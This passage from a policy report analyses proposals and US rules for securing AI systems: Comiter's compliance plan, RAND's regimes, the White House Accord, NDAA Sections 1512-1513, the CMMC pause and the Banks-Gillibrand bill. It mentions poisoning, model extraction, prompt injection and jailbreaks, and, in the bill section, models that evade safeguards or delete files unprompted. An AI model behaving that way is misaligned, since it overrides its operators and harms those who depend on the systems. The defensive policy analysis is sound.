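Comiter's design combines the first two approaches, because it would bind both high-risk private users and companies that sell AI to the government. The payment-card regime he modeled it on is closest to industry certification.

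RAND's illustration of the government-enforced approach sorts general-purpose models by the amount of computation used to train them, with the strictest tier above 10^26 operations, while Comiter would sort systems by the harm that an attack could do. A regulator can estimate computation more easily than harm, which makes disputes over coverage easier to settle. But a car's sign detector is not a general-purpose model, so RAND's strictest regime would leave it out even though driverless cars are Comiter's clearest case. None of the four approaches requires an organization to ask whether it should use AI for a particular job.

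RAND's illustration is much more specific than Comiter's proposal about incident reporting, failed audits and fines. Developers would have 72 hours to report a significant security incident. After a failed audit, they might get 30 days to fix a critical problem and 90 days for a moderate one. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and grow daily, up to a cap tied to the company's revenue. Comiter left such details to each regulator, which allows for differences between industries but makes it hard to predict how much pressure a company would face.

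### What existing compliance regimes suggest

Organizations often fail to do what they say they do, and this is the lesson from older regimes most relevant to Comiter's plan. The US health department at first relied mainly on self-assessments to enforce HIPAA, the law that protects patients' records. When it began auditing a sample of organizations, it found widespread noncompliance, with many lacking basic safeguards. The Defense Department found similar problems among its contractors. Comiter's suitability test is also a self-assessment, and a regulator that never checked any of the results would probably receive many poor assessments.

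Checking compliance takes staff. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and incidents rose. Slow approvals in FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal use, led some agencies to use uncertified services. Comiter would spread enforcement over many regulators, each of which would need staff who understand attacks on AI. The single institute RAND proposes could concentrate this expertise, but its staff would know less about cars or policing.

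The payment-card regime has also had trouble with its compliance checks. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some of the scanning tools did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, so some businesses received certificates despite serious weaknesses. Detecting weaknesses would be harder under an AI regime, because testers have no complete list of the alterations that might fool a model.

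The electricity industry shows the risk of relying on voluntary standards. Its reliability body ran a voluntary regime for years, but some companies did not fully comply, and the body asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005. Government regimes can also lapse or become outdated. The legal authority for the chemical plant program expired in 2023, and officials went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, a delay that would make guidance for AI nearly useless.

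The researchers also found a trade-off between detailed and flexible rules. Detailed rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they can encourage companies to treat compliance as a checklist. Flexible rules suit a wider range of organizations, but small ones may lack the staff to apply them. Small health-care providers, for example, struggled with the risk assessments HIPAA requires. The suitability test is very flexible, so small organizations would have the same difficulty with it. A regulator could help by publishing worked examples for common uses, much as the health department published templates and interactive tools.

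### The White House Accord

The US government has so far followed an approach close to RAND's fourth. A June 2026 executive order set up a process for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced AI for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that participation was voluntary. On September 29, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

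*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models during training and use. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no regulatory requirements, although it allows that laws might eventually make sense.

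At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the January date, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

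An outside auditor is a stronger check than the voluntary consultation in Comiter's suitability test. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. The January commitment is to internal standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own rules without showing that the rules were adequate. Under Comiter's plan, a regulator would at least set the requirements and could act if a company failed to meet them.

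The accord is also mostly about what models might help people do, such as develop chemical weapons, and about models that break into computer systems in ways their developers did not intend. Comiter was worried instead about outsiders who manipulate a model. These concerns overlap when an attacker uses hidden instructions to make a model misuse its access, and a control that blocks the misuse would help whatever the cause. That control would not stop a poisoned dataset from making a model misread medical scans. The commitments also apply only to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so they do not require a hospital that buys one to consider whether it should use AI for the job.

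## The Department of Defense, from the 2019 proposal to contract rules

The White House Accord leaves AI companies to police themselves. The Department of Defense can require more, because companies have to accept its terms to win its contracts. Comiter thought the military badly needed such terms, partly for reasons that apply to few other users of AI.

### Captured drones and shared data

Comiter compared military AI to the German officers who searched aerial photographs for the shapes and markings of tanks before D-Day. Knowing this, the Allies set out inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and the Germans expected the invasion at Calais. Image-recognition software also looks for patterns, but an enemy can fool it with much subtler changes.

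Armies routinely lose drones and weapons in combat. Many of these will carry an AI model on board, because an enemy can jam the link to a distant data center. In the Belfer Center report, Comiter asks the military to guard such a model like any other sensitive technology on a downed aircraft. Encryption protects the model only partly, since the drone has to decrypt it to run it. An enemy who extracts the model from one drone endangers every other drone that runs it, as is also true of self-driving cars.

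Military datasets are expensive to collect and label, so the services have good reason to share them. The department's 2019 plans called for shared data and reusable tools. Comiter warned that the theft or poisoning of one shared dataset could create weaknesses throughout the military. Relying on outside workers to label the data would add to the danger. Google had already relied on such workers for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video.

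Separate datasets for each system would limit the damage, but the military would pay for the same work many times over. One well-guarded dataset may also be safer than ten poorly guarded ones. The military would probably do better to keep few copies and control who can use them, while accepting that a breach will be serious.

Attacks on military AI systems are hard to detect because an enemy may hold back a working attack until a decisive moment. Comiter suggests watching for break-ins to the computers that hold data and models, and investigating when a system's performance drops unexpectedly. Such an investigation could come too late, since the first drop may happen in the battle the enemy was waiting for. The military therefore has to find weaknesses in peacetime by attacking its own systems.

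### The jobs Comiter handed out

Comiter wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018, to run the compliance program because the center already had central control over significant military AI projects. But the center's overarching goal was "accelerating the delivery of AI-enabled capabilities". An office with that goal would be a poor judge of whether a project should use AI at all, a conflict Comiter does not discuss.

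Comiter wanted the department as a whole to warn military users and suppliers about AI attacks and how to prevent them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund models that are harder to fool, as it had begun to do with its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception program. He also wanted every DARPA-funded AI research project to include a discussion of the vulnerabilities it might introduce, and he wanted researchers to develop shared security tests, much like safety tests for cars.

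Comiter thought the United States might also develop attacks on other countries' automated weapons, then use the same techniques to test its own. American forces are unlikely to face AI attacks in battle before a war with an advanced enemy, so these tests may be their best practice.

Attack tools can leak, however. Comiter cites EternalBlue, a National Security Agency hacking tool that attackers later used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Disclosing a weakness can help even when nobody can patch it, because an operator who learns of a specific attack can add a human check, retrain the model on examples of it or withdraw the system. Comiter argues that the usual reason for disclosure, letting operators patch the weakness, disappears in such cases, but his own response plans depend on operators finding out.

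### The 2021 commission and the end of the Joint AI Center

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, addressed the same threat in its final report of March 2021. It urged agencies to work out how adversaries could attack their most important AI systems and how to defend them. It also urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to create red teams that would try to break those systems, and to consider sharing the teams across government because the necessary skills were scarce.

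In 2022 the Pentagon merged the Joint AI Center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office could have taken on the role Comiter had in mind, but the law Congress passed in December 2025 gives the work to the secretary of defense, who can choose which office does it.

### What Congress ordered in December 2025

The annual defense authorization act became law on December 18, 2025. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress gave the secretary 180 days, which ran out on June 16, 2026, to develop and implement an AI security policy for the whole department. The policy must address threats specific to AI, including:

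- model tampering, and malicious code hidden in the file that stores a model
- prompt injection, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers
- leaks of data and attacks through suppliers

It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, and cover staff training. Separately, the secretary had to review how well the department's existing practices work and report to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees by August 31, 2026. The report had to cover the use of unauthorized AI software, including models from companies in foreign countries of concern, and any extra powers or resources the department needs.

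Section 1512 doesn't require the department to publish the policy or the report. The committees could have both documents even if the department hasn't shared them with contractors or the public, so the lack of public copies would be weak evidence that the department had missed its deadlines.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires. The secretary must then amend the defense procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow it. The requirement covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under a defense contract, so it could bind a cloud provider that never trained a model.

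Besides the finished product, the section covers source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data, details of the methods used and the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy. These are mostly the "soft" assets that Comiter wanted organizations to guard like passwords, though that doesn't mean Congress drew on his report. The framework must also deal with insider threats, poisoned data, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

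Both sections concentrate on people who steal or alter the AI system, so they may not cover Comiter's main military example. In that example, an enemy changes the radar signature of its own aircraft without touching the American model or its data. Section 1513 covers "all relevant aspects" of security, which the secretary could read to include this kind of attack. But the proportionality clause makes a narrower reading more likely, because it ties the level of security to the risks of the technology "being stolen or tampered with".

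That clause otherwise resembles Comiter's aim of focusing on uses where an attack would do the most harm. The framework must prioritize the most capable AI systems, and its strictest rules must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. But capability is an imperfect guide to how much harm an attack would do. A simple model that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones could matter more in a battle than a highly capable general-purpose assistant.

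Section 1513 also requires the secretary to weigh the benefits of security rules against the downside of slowing AI down, which is a different comparison from the one in the suitability test. The military could follow both sections fully without considering whether a job needs AI. Meanwhile, adoption has moved quickly. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put frontier AI on its classified networks.

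Section 1513 sets only one fixed deadline, June 16, 2026, for a status update to Congress. The framework must include its own timelines, but the law gives no date for finishing the framework or changing the procurement rules. Comiter wanted companies to comply before they could sell AI to the government, but Section 1513 imposes no such condition on the department's suppliers until the department writes the contract rules.

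### The suspension of third-party checks

Congress told the secretary to build the framework onto existing programs as far as feasible, and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) as one of them. The department created CMMC in 2020 to make sure its contractors follow cybersecurity rules, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. CMMC checks whether companies protect sensitive but unclassified government information. It would be a sensible base for rules against the theft of models and data, but its assessors would need new skills to judge whether a dataset contains poisoned examples.

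The department planned to introduce the program in phases. In Phase I, contractors mostly assess themselves. Phase II, due to begin on November 10, 2026, would have required many companies that handle sensitive information to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm. The department suspended Phase II on July 13, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), the department told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments and for the government assessments at CMMC's highest level from solicitations and existing contracts.

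Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, explained the pause in a memorandum quoted by Ramish and Prince (2026) in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, calling CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base rapidly. Small companies had to pay for the assessment, for gathering evidence and for fixing any problems. Assessors were also scarce. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* counts 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025, and notes GAO's warning that the Pentagon had not shown whether they could meet demand.

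The suspension doesn't repeal Section 1513, and contractors still have to protect defense information. The department could write AI requirements into contracts and let companies assess themselves, but RAND's history of older regimes shows that self-assessment has tended to hide poor compliance. A company that lies can still be sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes contractors for knowingly cheating the government. The threat of a lawsuit is a deterrent, but someone has to discover the lie first, and by then an enemy may have the model.

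### "Compliance doesn't equal security"

The department asked industry how to reform CMMC and received over 1,100 responses, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. Davies said that more than half favored the pause and some level of reform. The responses are good evidence that the program was unpopular, but poor evidence about whether outside assessments improve security, because many of the respondents would have had to pay for the assessments.

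The responses may also have been about burdens other than the outside assessments. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a post by a company that sells CMMC services, relays a news report on internal summaries of 997 responses. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and confusion over which information they had to protect. Many of these costs come from the underlying security rules, which remain in force. If that account is right, suspending the assessments will save contractors less than the department hopes.

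Davies raised the more basic objection that "compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment only records a company's condition on the day it takes place. She wants continuous checks that keep pace with the threat. She also complained that CMMC protects data but doesn't help a manufacturer keep its production line running through an attack.

The objection is right that an assessment shows compliance at only one point in time, which is a particular problem for AI because a contractor might retrain its model a week after passing. But a self-assessment has the same weakness and is less reliable. Until the department has continuous checks in place, the suspension leaves it with that weakness and fewer independent inspections. Davies said the assessors asked how the department would prove that contractors follow federal policy, and she conceded that it still had to resolve this.

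The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and has an obvious interest in the outcome, supported cutting unnecessary cost and duplicate paperwork but defended the program's reliance on private firms. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, also opposed loosening the standard. According to Hive Systems, the reform task force had sketched several options by October, including clearer guidance for assessors and a narrower restart of Phase II, but the department had approved none of them.

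Some of Comiter's program would meet Davies's objection and some would not:

| Requirement | When the work happens |
|---|---|
| Suitability test | Before building, and once for systems already in use |
| Questions about data | Each time an organization collects a dataset |
| Limits on sharing data | All the time |
| Protection of data and models | All the time |
| Watching for break-ins and rehearsals | All the time |
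| Response plans | Written in advance, used after an attack |
| Map of shared parts | Whenever a system or its parts change |

Comiter sets no schedule for updating the map, so its entry is an inference, based on the fact that an old map would be useless in an emergency. The suitability test is the requirement most likely to become outdated. A drone's target-recognition system might pass because nobody outside the military has its training data, but that result becomes wrong as soon as an enemy captures a drone or steals the dataset. The military could repeat the test after any such loss, after a major retraining and before using the system for a new job. This would take less work than monthly testing and would catch the changes that matter most.

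Someone would still need to check continuous monitoring. A contractor with excellent detection software can ignore its alarms or not report what it finds. An outside assessor could review how the company handled its last few alarms, which would be better evidence than a written policy.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

A bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require large AI contractors to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any theft or sabotage of their models or data (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, subject to other conditions. At least every 90 days, these companies would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete.

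A company would have 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. Defense contractors already have the same deadline for cyber incidents that affect certain defense information. The bill would extend the duty to more of what an AI company holds, including the weights of a commercial model that contains no government secrets. For serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior, a company would have seven days after discovering that the problem is material. A company that is slow to reach that conclusion could report much later.

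The bill also covers models that have evaded safeguards or taken "unprompted autonomous actions". Comiter's program doesn't cover these because it deals only with deliberate attacks. If a model with access to a military network starts deleting files that nobody asked it to delete, there may be no attacker. A response plan written for a hacked model would still help, since operators would need to cut off the model's access and replace it in either case. But they would also have to monitor what the model does, and the suitability test would need a question about the harm it could do without an attacker.

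The $100 million threshold exempts small firms, which avoids the complaint that ended CMMC's second phase. It would also exempt a small company that makes a target classifier, even if an attack on that classifier could get soldiers killed. Contractors would write the reports themselves, so the department would still need a way to find out what they had omitted.

The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on October 8, 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The next defense authorization act may be a better route. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes a similar reporting duty that Banks worked on for that act. In the House, Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed voluntary guidance on insider threats for AI contractors.
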